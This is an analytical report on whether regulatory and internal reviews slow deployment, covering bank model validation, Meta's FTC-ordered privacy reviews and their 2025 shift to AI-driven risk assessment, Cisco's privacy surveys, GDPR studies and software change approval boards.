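If the average rose from 20 weeks to 30 at banks that got the guidance in 2011, and from 20 to 24 at FDIC banks over the same years, the estimated effect would be 10 − 4 = 6 extra weeks. The subtraction removes whatever slowed both groups equally, such as a shortage of statisticians, but not anything that affected only one group. Large banks faced new stress-testing rules after the financial crisis, and FDIC banks are often smaller, so the researcher would need to match banks by size and business. Some FDIC banks may also have followed the guidance before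 they had to, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

The $30 billion threshold in SR 26-2 makes a second test possible. Banks slightly above and below it are probably similar, but the new guidance is aimed mainly at the larger ones. If their approval times for ordinary machine-learning models diverged after April 2026, the guidance would be a plausible cause. The difference may be hard to detect, because the threshold is flexible and few banks are close to it. The test would also compare light guidance with almost none, so it couldn't show what effect the stricter 2011 version had.

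Banks may already hold much of the data. SR 11-7 called for them to list models in development and recently retired models as well as those in use. An inventory with dates would therefore show abandoned projects, which ordinary records of approval times omit. It could also show which models a bank later paused or repaired, so researchers could measure the time to stable deployment rather than just to first launch. For generative AI, this works only if banks record the same dates in their separate AI inventories, most of which seem to be about a year old.

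## Privacy review at Meta, 2019 to 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before release. This duty comes from a legal settlement, unlike model validation at banks, which was a matter of guidance. In July 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to these reviews and a $5 billion penalty to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had begun investigating after a developer passed Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

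### What the order required

A federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, and four days later the FTC issued the terms in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Before introducing any new or modified product, service or practice that used people's information, the company had to assess the privacy risks, the safeguards against them, and whether users had received enough notice and, if necessary, given consent. It also had to record the reviewers' decision, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

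The order included a form of risk tiering, in which changes that posed a material risk needed a written report as well as a review. The FTC's examples were completely new products, products for minors, and products using health, financial or biometric information. The report had to list any known safeguards the company had decided against, with a reason for each. Every quarter, compliance officers had to send these reports and a list of all privacy decisions to the chief executive and an independent assessor.

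The order set no deadline for these reviews and didn't require a person to carry them out. The FTC also told the company to adjust its privacy programme when more efficient ways of controlling the risks became available. The company could therefore choose how much of the work to give to people, as long as the reviews were effective.

Facebook had some form of privacy review before 2019. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required it to run a privacy programme, and in 2019 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so properly. Any delay after 2019 would therefore show the effect of making a weaker review stricter, not of introducing review for the first time.

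### Zuckerberg's forecast

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected the new process to slow the company down. On the day of the settlement he wrote that the process would require hundreds of engineers and more than a thousand people in total, and that "it will take longer to build new products", according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook earnings beat back bad news, but privacy issues may slow sales* (2019). David Wehner, the finance chief, warned investors that some product development would become harder, slower and more expensive.

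Zuckerberg also saw an advantage in the settlement, telling analysts the same day that it "sets clearer expectations and gives us a foundation to build on" (Abril, 2019, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Sounds Off on $5 Billion FTC Settlement*). The two remarks are compatible, because a company can know better what its regulator wants and still take longer to do it. Zuckerberg didn't say that the clarity would make up for the extra work.

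Both men had reasons to stress the delay. Executives protect themselves from lawsuits by warning investors about possible problems, and a company that has just paid a record privacy penalty wants to look as if it is making sacrifices. But the two men would run the process and had no product to sell by exaggerating the delay, so their forecast deserves more weight than a software vendor's claim about its own tools. It was still only a forecast, and Meta has never published figures showing how much longer its products took to build.

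### How a feature went through review

If an Instagram team wanted to suggest accounts to follow by using the phone numbers in people's contact lists, someone first had to gather information about the feature and fill in a standard form. This often took experts hours, Michel Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Meta's March 2026 account of its system. Protti has led the company's product privacy work since the settlement.

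Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* from January 2025 describes the next steps. Privacy experts from several departments examined the project and decided what had to change before launch. They judged it against eight expectations, including collecting as little data as possible and keeping it no longer than necessary. In this example, they might have told the team to delete the phone numbers of people who don't use Instagram. If the team disagreed, the dispute went to senior product and policy managers and ultimately to Zuckerberg. A later technical check confirmed that the engineers had built the agreed safeguards.

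The company has published how many reviews it does, but the figures don't all count the same thing.

| When Meta reported it | Volume of reviews | People working mainly on privacy | Spending on the privacy programme since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Average of 1,200 products and features a month | Not given | More than $5 billion expected by the end of the year |
| January 2024 | Average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month | More than 3,000 | $5.5 billion |
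| January 2025 | Average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month | More than 3,000 | More than $8 billion |
| March 2026 | Tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year | Not given | Not given |

The first two rows come from Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) and Protti (2024), in *Investing in Privacy*. Monthly reviews rose about 17%, from 1,200 to 1,400, and Meta said partial automation, which drew on past reviews of similar projects, let it handle that many launches. The increase to "tens of thousands" a year may be smaller than it looks, because 1,400 privacy reviews a month is already 16,800 a year and the 2026 figure comes from a broader programme that also covers safety and security.

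None of these figures shows how long a review took. In a steady queue, the number of reviews in progress equals the number finished per month multiplied by the average review time in months. Meta could therefore have finished 1,400 a month with reviews averaging two weeks and about 650 in progress, or with reviews averaging three months and 4,200 in progress. Readers could calculate the average time from the number in progress, but Meta has published neither.

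Product teams also spent an average of six to eight weeks, twice a year, on what Meta calls privacy roadmapping, in which they set aside part of their future work for privacy improvements. These weeks, as many as 16 a year, should not all be counted as delay, because Meta doesn't say how many hours a week the planning took or whether other work stopped during it.

Meta doesn't report how many launches the reviewers blocked. The quarterly lists that the order requires should contain this information, and the FTC can ask for them, but they are not public. Even those lists would not include any project that a team dropped because it expected a refusal.

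### What the outside assessors found

The order required an independent assessment of the programme's first six months and then one every two years for 20 years. The assessor could not rely mainly on what management said. The assessments are therefore the best evidence on whether the reviews worked, but they were meant to test how well the programme protected people's information, not how quickly it made decisions.

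Accounts of the first assessment, from mid-2021, differ in emphasis. Insurance Journal (2023) names the assessor as the consulting firm Protiviti and reports that, according to the FTC, it found "gaps and weaknesses" in how the company had organised its programme and a need for substantial additional work. Protti (2021), in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, emphasised that the key elements of an effective programme were in place. He also listed improvements the assessor wanted, including more consistency and automation. So one motive for the later redesign dates back to at least 2021 and came partly from outside the company.

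In May 2023 the FTC used this assessment to argue for a much stricter order. According to Wilson Sonsini (2023), a law firm, FTC staff considered the gaps serious and numerous enough to "present substantial risks to the public". Fortune (2023) reports that the agency wanted to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until an independent assessor was satisfied with the privacy programme.

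Meta (2024) replied in a legal filing that the FTC had relied on an outdated assessment of a new programme. It said that many of the gaps concerned documentation, or processes that went beyond the order's requirements, and that the next assessment, in 2023, found no gaps in the vast majority of safeguards. Meta chose its quotations to win a case, but the FTC had also chosen the older, less favourable assessment. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because many details, including how many safeguards had gaps, are blacked out in the public versions of both sides' documents.

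The proposed pause would have banned launches, and avoiding such a ban is the best argument that Meta's reviews could save time overall. At 1,200 reviews a month, a three-month pause could have held up about 3,600 launches. A review process good enough to prevent that might be worth some delay to each product. But this argument applies only to a company whose regulator might impose such a ban, and nobody knows how likely one was in Meta's case. The dispute was still in court in November 2026, when a Meta lawyer argued that the federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

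### The 2025 redesign

In February 2025 The Information reported that Meta's privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches. Product teams would get the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product, according to a passage from the report quoted by Social Media Today. TipRanks reported that a company memo described some existing practices as "risk-averse". Meta replied that it was not relaxing its data controls and that it regularly improved its processes to identify risks better and streamline decisions.

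In May, the broadcaster NPR obtained internal documents that gave more detail. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, report that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which covered privacy, possible harm to minors, and the spread of false or violent content. Until then, people had done almost all of these assessments and had to approve an update before it went out to billions of users.

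Under the new system, the Instagram team from the earlier example would fill in a questionnaire about its feature. In most cases an AI system would then give an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would confirm that it had met these requirements, then launch. Human review was no longer the default. A person would review the project if it involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback, and the team would decide whether to ask for that review.

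This almost certainly reduced the time to decision for routine changes, because teams no longer had to wait for a person. The effect on time to first deployment is less certain, because teams still have to fill in the questionnaire and build the safeguards, and the old review had caused no delay where it ran alongside longer engineering work.

Meta says the change makes decisions simpler and more consistent, and gives reviewers more time for difficult projects. Consistency helps product teams that can't predict what their reviewer will want. Medical researchers have had the same problem when hospital ethics boards demanded conflicting changes to the same study. Software that applies one set of rules to every questionnaire should be more predictable, but it will also repeat any mistake in those rules across every similar product.

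Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI. She added that people would still have to check the system.

### What current and former staff objected to

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that the company could streamline its reviews but thought that pushing automation too far would make them worse. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. He also said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Meta, however, describes privacy as a core component of its engineers' performance evaluations. Both claims could be true if privacy counts towards an engineer's rating but launching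 products counts for more.

Krieger's objection is about incentives. Reviewers tend to be too cautious because they get little blame for delay, whereas Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Letting product teams decide whether a project needs human review probably replaces some excessive caution with excessive optimism. Outsiders can't tell whether that is an improvement without figures on blocked launches, because it depends on how cautious the reviewers were.

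A former executive told Allyn and Bond that launching more products faster with less scrutiny would increase risks. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders examine each Meta launch closely and regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. This second objection is the rework argument that if automated review misses more of these problems, products will launch sooner but take longer to reach stable deployment.

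Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but according to documents that Allyn and Bond saw, it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety and youth risk. Few people would call products directed at minors low-risk, and the FTC's order treats any such product as a material privacy risk. Automating these reviews would not necessarily break the order, since Meta could still produce the written report.

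The critics predicted harm but gave no examples of harm the new system had caused, which is understandable because the change was only weeks old. Some were defending work they had done themselves. Most spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, so readers can't judge how much each knew.

Meta's main answer was that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. How much this helps depends on how many decisions it audits. Suppose automation handles 90% of 1,400 reviews a month, or 1,260, and misses a serious risk in one out of 200. It would miss about six serious risks a month. If auditors rechecked a random 5% of these decisions, or 63, they would have about a 27% chance of examining at least one of the six. They would do better by concentrating on sensitive products, but Meta hasn't published how it chooses cases, how many it checks or what it finds.

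### Staff cuts and Meta's account in 2026

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. The news came from a memo, obtained by Business Insider, in which Protti wrote that the company had moved from bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process and so needed fewer people in some areas.

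Staff cuts can offset part of the time that automation saves. In the earlier queue example, 9 cases arrive each week. Suppose automation handles 90% of them and staff could finish 7 of the harder remaining cases a week. The last row shows the result if the company then cut four fifths of that capacity.

| | Cases a week needing a person | Cases staff can finish a week | Average time for those cases | Average time for all cases |
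|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 9 | 10 | 1 week | 1 week |
| After, with the same staff | 0.9 | 7 | 0.16 weeks | 0.016 weeks |
| After, with four fifths of capacity cut | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2 weeks | 0.2 weeks |

In the last row, the average review is five times as fast as before automation, but difficult cases take twice as long. A company could truthfully advertise the faster average while its most novel products waited longer, so an average time for all reviews, if Meta ever publishes one, would not show whether difficult cases had slowed down. There is no sign that Meta cut staff as deeply as in this example. A hundred jobs would be about 3% of the more than 3,000 people it had working mainly on privacy, though probably a larger share of those who reviewed products.

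By March 2026 Meta had turned its privacy review into a wider "Risk Review" built around AI. Protti wrote that the system fills in documents, finds the relevant legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working. In most cases AI does the first review, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and high-impact questions. He said the result was faster and more accurate but gave no times, error rates or number of problems caught. It is also unclear whether the experts check every decision before launch or only a sample afterwards. If they check every one, a product may still have to wait for a person.

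Scanning code during development could save time by preventing rework. If the system warns the Instagram team about stored phone numbers on the day an engineer writes the code, the team can fix the problem before other parts of the feature depend on it. A human committee that sees the project only near launch can't do this. But because the saving would come from checking earlier, human reviewers who joined at the design stage might achieve some of it too.

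Independent evidence on the new system may come in 2027. The first assessment ended in spring 2021 and later ones cover two years each, so the one that began in spring 2025, as the automation was spreading, should end in spring 2027. The assessor will have to judge how well the new safeguards work, but the order doesn't require review times to be reported, and the public may again see only parts of the report.

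Launch times in Europe could be used to test whether automation sped up deployment. According to an internal announcement that Allyn and Bond describe, decisions about products and data for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. A researcher with Meta's records could compare how long similar features took to launch in Europe and elsewhere, before and after the automation. If Europe's lag grew from four weeks to seven, for example, automation might explain the extra three. New European rules could also increase the lag, so the researcher would have to exclude features they affected.

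### Why human review can't take the credit

Meta now presents its risk review as a way to move faster, but the process sped up because most teams no longer have to wait for a person. In 2019 the company expected a stricter review to slow it down, and at least some of the time it saved six years later was time its own reviews had been taking. It is unknown whether products now launch sooner than they did before the 2019 settlement, since the automated process could be much faster than the human one and still slower than what came before.

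Human reviewers did contribute to the change, because Meta used their past decisions to automate later ones, which a company with no earlier reviews couldn't have done. This is a reason to keep good records of decisions, but it doesn't show that the original reviews sped up any launch. Because the FTC's order has required some review throughout, we can compare mostly automated review with mostly human review at Meta, but not reviewed launches with unreviewed ones.

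## Company privacy programmes and delays in sales

Meta's newer system checks code for privacy problems while engineers are writing it. This is a form of privacy by design, which means building data protection into a product from the start rather than checking for it at the end. The designers of a running app, for example, might keep users' routes on their phones instead of collecting them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, made this approach compulsory in May 2018. Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". If a project is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the organisation must also do a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks and safeguards, before it uses the data. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

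Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. Several said that organisations mostly do privacy impact assessments as an afterthought, when the product is harder to change. One said that an early assessment saves resources by finding problems before deployment, while five complained that assessments take a lot of time. These are professional opinions, and the researchers didn't time any assessments. They note that there is still little robust evidence of tangible benefits.

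### Cisco's surveys

The figures companies most often use to show that privacy programmes save time come from Cisco, which sells networking and security products. Cisco (2018) surveyed nearly 3,000 security professionals, asking whether customers' privacy concerns lengthened their sales cycle and, if so, by how many weeks. Respondents also rated their organisation's privacy processes on a five-level scale, from "ad hoc" (informal and incomplete) to "optimized" (regularly reviewed and improved). The average delay was 16.8 weeks at the lowest level and fell with each level above it, to 9.8, 5.1, 4.4 and 3.4 weeks.

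Delays also varied with how firms organised their privacy staff. They averaged 9.8 weeks where one central team did the work, 7.1 where staff were spread across departments, and 4.6 where firms combined the two. A central team could easily become a bottleneck, but the firms with mixed teams may have been more mature, in which case their shorter delays partly reflect that maturity.

Cisco's next two surveys used different measures of privacy programmes. *Maximizing the value of your data privacy investments* (2019) compared firms by how ready they said they were for GDPR, and *From Privacy to Profit* (2020) used firms' own scores for seven parts of their privacy programme, such as training and risk assessment.

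| Survey | How Cisco sorted firms | Delay with the weakest programmes | Delay with the strongest | Gap | Firms reporting any delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Self-rated maturity | 16.8 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 13.4 weeks | 65% |
| 2019 (sales to existing customers) | Self-reported readiness for GDPR | 5.4 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 87% |
| 2020 | Self-scored accountability | 5.5 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 62% |

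Anyone who quotes only the 2018 survey therefore reports a gap almost seven times as large as in either of the next two. The average delay for all firms also halved in a year, from 7.8 weeks to 3.9. In a blog post, Cisco (2019) attributed this to organisations getting better at answering customers' privacy questions. That may be part of the reason, but the average fell from 13.0 weeks to 2.9 in Mexico and from 12.1 to 4.1 in Japan, and it is hard to believe that companies there improved so much in one year.

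Changes in the survey are a more likely explanation for much of the drop. In 2019 Cisco surveyed fewer countries and reported delays separately for existing customers and for prospects, whose average was 4.7 weeks. A few extreme answers could also have raised the 2018 averages, since some respondents reported delays of 50 to 100 weeks. If a tenth of a group reports 100 weeks, those answers alone add 10 weeks to the group's average. Medians would have shown whether this happened, but Cisco published only averages.

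### What the delays consist of

Cisco measured how many weeks customers' privacy concerns held up a sale, not how long a product spent in internal review. These sales delays affect adoption but not the date of first deployment. A firm could spend months on its own privacy review and still report a short sales delay.

Among the 2019 respondents, 49% attributed delays to investigating a customer's specific or unusual requirements, 42% to translating privacy information into the customer's language, and 39% to the customer needing to learn more about the seller's policies. A firm that has already documented what its product does with data can answer customers' questions faster. Redesigning the product to meet the customer's requirements, which privacy by design is supposed to prevent, was a reason for 38%. These are shares of respondents, so they don't show how many weeks of delay each problem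 caused.

A company reviews a product once but may sell it thousands of times, so even a small reduction in the delay per sale could matter. Suppose a more thorough review postpones launch by 8 weeks but shortens the delay in each sale from 5.4 weeks to 3.4. A customer who wanted the product on the original launch date gets it 6 weeks later, while one who first asks about it a year later gets it 2 weeks sooner. Whether this speeds adoption overall depends on how many customers come later.

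Interviews provide some evidence that good documents from the seller shorten the buyer's own checks. Cisco's *Privacy Gains* (2019), which draws on interviews with privacy professionals, reports that sales delays often arise during contract negotiations. A privacy lawyer told Wairimu and colleagues that very large vendors offer impact assessments of their own tools because customers can reuse much of the content and save a lot of time. But another interviewee said that some vendors' assessments were too thin to accept, and a third called them intentionally vague. A buyer who receives a vague assessment still has to do the work, and may lose time reviewing the vendor's version first.

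Certificates from outside auditors could also replace some of the buyer's checks. In the 2020 survey, 82% of respondents said privacy certifications were a factor in their buying decisions, and Cisco (2024) put the share at 98%. But a buyer can require a certificate and still ask all the usual questions, so these answers don't show that certification saves time.

### Whether better programmes caused the shorter delays

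The same person rated the privacy programme and estimated the delay, which is a serious weakness. Someone frustrated with their employer may well rate the programme poorly and also remember long delays, even if the two are unrelated. The respondents were security professionals, who may know little about how long sales take.

Differences between industries can't explain the whole 2018 gap. IT-Online's *business delays as privacy fears mount* (2018) gives the two longest industry averages as 19 weeks in government and 10.2 in healthcare. If industry alone explained the 16.8-week average at the least mature firms, at least three quarters of them would have to be in government (0.75 × 19 + 0.25 × 10.2 = 16.8), which is implausible in a survey that covered all major industries. Differences between countries can't explain the whole gap either, because the slowest group of countries averaged only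 15.4 weeks. Industry and country together could still account for a good part of the gap.

The 2-week gap in 2019 is much easier to explain without any benefit from privacy programmes. Average delays that year ranged from 2.2 weeks in Turkey to 5.5 in Spain, so a different mix of countries in each group could produce a gap of that size. Spain had the longest delays despite having the highest share of firms ready for GDPR, at 76%. Readiness may still have helped individual Spanish firms, but it evidently wasn't the main influence on how long customers took.

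Firm size could make privacy spending look more or less useful than it is. In Cisco's 2020 survey, firms with at least 10,000 employees spent an average of $1.9 million a year on privacy, compared with $800,000 at those with 250 to 499. Large firms may face fewer privacy questions because customers already trust them, which would make the spending look more useful. They may also sell to large, cautious buyers who ask more questions, which would make it look less useful. Cisco didn't publish sales delays by firm size.

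Reverse causation is also plausible, with a company's sales experience determining how it rates its privacy programme. A company that makes a simple product and collects little personal data will get few privacy questions, so its staff can easily believe that their processes are excellent. A company that loses a large sale over a privacy question discovers gaps in its programme and rates itself lower.

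Cisco also has an interest in the result, since it sells security products and advises companies to invest in privacy. In a press release, Cisco (2019) announced that sales delays had fallen by 50% and described this as a benefit for organisations that had invested in privacy. But the 50% is the drop in the average for all firms from one survey to the next, including those that had invested little. Cisco published enough detail for readers to check this, which is more than many vendors do.

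Later editions rely more on asking respondents whether they benefit. Cisco's *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026) reports that 95% of more than 5,200 professionals with privacy responsibilities said privacy spending had reduced sales delays or friction. In 2019, when respondents picked benefits from a list, 37% chose this one. The 2026 respondents were judging their own work, and between 94% and 96% of them reported each of the six benefits they were asked about, including greater appeal to investors. Only 49% said they measured the value of privacy spending by its effect on sales, such as fewer delayed deals, so many of the others were presumably guessing about its effect on delays.

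A company could run its own test of the idea by sending ready-made privacy documents to a random half of its prospective customers and comparing how long each half takes to sign. Nobody would have to skip a risk check. However, the test would only measure the value of having answers ready, and a company might be able to write good answers without a formal review.

### What GDPR did to apps and start-ups

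Economists have studied privacy rules with better data than Cisco's, and most of their findings suggest that the rules slow deployment. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that quickly became popular fell by nearly as much, so the law also deterred apps that people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third.

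GDPR applies to any firm that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the firm is, so there were few unaffected apps to compare with. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Google removed many of the missing apps in a purge of outdated and low-quality ones. The number of apps in Google's store fell by 116,654 on a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, and there was no similar collapse in Apple's store. This is a strong objection to blaming GDPR for the whole loss of existing apps, but a weaker one to blaming it for the fall in new apps, although Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's stricter checks and changes to its search results also contributed to that fall.

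Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's purge can't explain these decisions, because the developers made them themselves. The true shares may be higher, because the survey missed developers who had left the business.

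The studies of start-up funding have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in EU and American technology ventures before and after the law took effect. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* gives the paper's estimates as 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money per deal. These estimates cover only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly regulators would enforce the law. The later journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, also used ventures in the rest of the world for comparison and still found a decline, especially for newer firms and those that depend on data.

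Some of the decline came from investors' caution about distant companies. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and shifted towards ventures closer to home. When they invested in Europe, they relied more on joint deals led by EU investors, who presumably understood the law better.

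None of these results shows how a company's own privacy programme affects its speed. GDPR restricted how apps could use personal data for advertising, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising said their revenue had fallen. An internal review reduces revenue in this way only if it forbids something the law allows. The law also brought the threat of fines, which can put off investors however well a start-up manages its data. The studies counted apps and deals, and did not measure how long any one product took to launch.

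GDPR also created many of the questions that privacy programmes help companies answer. The share of firms reporting sales delays rose from 65% to 87% in Cisco's first survey after the law took effect. MediaPost's *The GDPR Bog* concluded from that survey that privacy slows sales, while Cisco concluded that investing in privacy speeds them up. Both could be right, because MediaPost looked at delays across all firms and Cisco compared well-prepared firms with badly prepared ones. A good programme may shorten the delays that the law causes, but a company can't count this as a gain over having no privacy rules.

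### How long privacy work takes developers

Software development records can show delays before launch, which Cisco's surveys leave out. Franke, Brantly and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance*, compared 15,731 proposed code changes that mentioned GDPR with the same number of other changes from the same open-source projects. The GDPR changes stayed open for a median of 418 days, and the others for a median of 1.8 days.

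These medians greatly exaggerate the difference. The paper's test statistic implies that a randomly chosen GDPR change stayed open longer than a randomly chosen other change only about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The medians can still be far apart if developers settle roughly half of all changes within days and leave the rest for a year or more, because the median then falls near the boundary between the two groups and a small shift can move it from days to years. GDPR changes were also larger, with a median of 57 added lines of code against 19, so they might have taken somewhat longer even if they had nothing to do with GDPR.

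Franke and colleagues also surveyed 56 open-source developers, most of them recruited through social media. Of those who had sought legal advice on GDPR, seven said it had helped and nine said it had slowed them down or otherwise got in the way. One wrote that a lawyer's advice "clarifies requirements and prevents misinterpretations". Another said the legal team struggled to interpret the law, and that "we have to change our design many times". Early advice can therefore prevent rework, but it can also cause rework if the advisers don't yet know what the law requires.

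Neither this study nor the interviews by Wairimu and colleagues compared early privacy assessments with late ones, as a test of privacy by design would require. A company with many projects could make that comparison by recording when each assessment began, how many hours it took and how much redesign followed. Teams that start early are probably better organised in other ways too, so the company would learn more if it chose at random which projects to assess early.

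## Approval boards for software changes

A careless software change can compromise privacy, stop payments or show customers the wrong prices, so many companies require approval before anyone alters a live system. Traditionally, a change advisory board gives that approval. Many software teams now rely instead on peer review, in which a colleague on the same team reads the change and automated tests check it.

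### A small change on each route

Suppose a developer at an online shop spends an hour fixing an address form that rejects postcodes typed with a space. If the shop has an approval board, she then writes a change request. According to sysdesign-wiki's *CAB approval gate (anti-pattern)*, the request describes the change, its risks, a plan for undoing it and a proposed installation time. Some organisations screen requests before the board sees them, as in Mojaloop's *Change management*, a guide for operators of an open-source payment system. Forrester's *The 3 Myths Of IT Change Management Are Holding You Back* describes board meetings, which can take hours, where people from across the company question each proposed change and dissect recent failures. An approved change then waits for a change window, a quiet period such as Saturday night when the company allows installations.

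With peer review, the developer submits the code itself. Automated tests check that the form still works, a colleague reads the few changed lines, and software installs the new version. The times in this table are invented but not unusual.

| Route | Step | Work | Average wait beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Developer writes the change request | 45 minutes | None |
| Board | A manager screens it | 10 minutes | 1 day |
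| Board | The board discusses it at a fortnightly meeting | 5 minutes | 7 days |
| Board | Staff install it in the Saturday window | 30 minutes | 4 days |
| Peer review | Automated tests run | 20 minutes | None |
| Peer review | A colleague reads the code | 15 minutes | 3 hours |
| Peer review | Software installs it | 10 minutes | None |

The board route takes 90 minutes of work and 12 days of waiting, while peer review takes 45 minutes of work and 3 hours of waiting. If the board sends the request back because a test plan is missing, the fix waits another two weeks. Weekly meetings would cut the average wait by three and a half days. But if the company installs changes only once a month, the fix would wait about two weeks on average even with instant approval. Infrequent releases are common in finance. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) describes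 a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which most firms changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter.

The table leaves out the work of writing and maintaining the automated tests that peer review relies on. Peer review can satisfy segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve each change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends recording these approvals in the development system, where auditors can find them.

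### What DORA measured

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of almost 1,000 people who work in or near software. DORA recruited them through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. DORA acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations familiar with DevOps, in which developers and operations staff work closely together.

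Respondents answered four questions about how their main application performed, and DORA used a clustering method to sort them into four groups. The table gives the median answers for the best and worst groups.

| Measure | Elite (20% of respondents) | Low (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| How often the team releases changes | Several times a day | Once every one to six months |
| Lead time, from finished code to live system | Under a day | One to six months |
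| Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | A week to a month |
| Share of changes that fail | 0–15% | 46–60% |

For most other topics, respondents rated how far they agreed with several statements, and DORA combined the answers into a score. It then used partial least squares, a technique that estimates many correlations together, controlling for industry and for whether an organisation had 5,000 or more employees. The link between approval processes and delivery performance was statistically significant at the 5% level, while most other links in the model met the much stricter 0.1% threshold.

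Respondents whose organisation required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. If half of all respondents worked under such a process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the other half. Most teams that needed this approval would therefore still be doing at least moderately well.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), an earlier and much larger survey by some of the same researchers, drew on more than 9,200 responses. It found that outside approval greatly reduced throughput, meaning how often and how quickly teams release changes. Outside approval had no effect on the time to restore service and only a negligible effect in reducing failed changes. The researchers' 2018 book *Accelerate*, as quoted in Johnston's *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*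 (2021), links outside approval to slower recovery as well. The surveys consistently link outside approval to slower releases and show no clear safety benefit, but their findings on recovery differ.

In DORA's survey, approval boards went with longer lead times. This is largely to be expected, because DORA's lead time includes any wait for approval after the code is finished. More surprisingly, boards didn't seem to prevent failures. But the survey measured failures crudely. Respondents placed their failure rate in one of six bands, and the best band ran from 0% to 15%. A board that cut failures from 10% of changes to 5% would have left its organisation in the same band, so the survey could easily have missed a useful effect.

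Companies also tend to put boards where the risk is greatest. If a board cuts the failure rate of a bank's payment system from 20% to 10%, and a simple website without a board also has a 10% failure rate, a survey comparing the two would show no benefit from the board. Reverse causation could make boards look even worse. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some low performers probably adopted boards because they were already performing badly.

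*Accelerate* called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". But *The New Change Management*, a blog post by the research and advisory company Forrester, argues that the research behind this claim tested whether approvals should be centralised, not whether a change process should exist.

### A clear process and a strict one

In its 2019 survey, DORA also asked whether people understood their approval process, whatever form it took. Respondents who knew the steps and expected to get through them in good time were 1.8 times as likely to be elite performers. DORA concluded that an organisation can improve delivery just by explaining its process better, even before it removes its board.

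This result matters because the strictness of an approval process does not determine its clarity. A board that publishes its criteria and meets every Tuesday is strict but clear. A process can also be lenient and still confuse people, as when senior engineers approve changes whenever they choose. An organisation that replaces a confusing board with clear peer review changes both strictness and clarity, and may credit the lighter process with a gain that came from the clearer rules.

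DORA's measure of clarity partly captures speed, because people who wait six weeks for every approval can't honestly say they expect to get through in good time, however well they know the rules. Elsewhere, DORA describes the same measure as one of a "lightweight, clearly understood" process. A company could run a cleaner test by giving a one-page guide to the existing rules to half of its teams, chosen at random, and comparing their lead times with those of the other half. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that a clear process helps, but not a precise estimate of how much.

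### A million changes at financial firms

The FCA analysed records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019. Such records are better evidence about failures than survey answers. The incident figures in Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* imply a sample of about 24 firms. Of the changes, 1.6% caused an incident, which meant more than 13,767 incidents, and 14% of those affected customers. The incident rate for changes that firms classed as major was 3.8%. Both incident rates would fall into DORA's best band.

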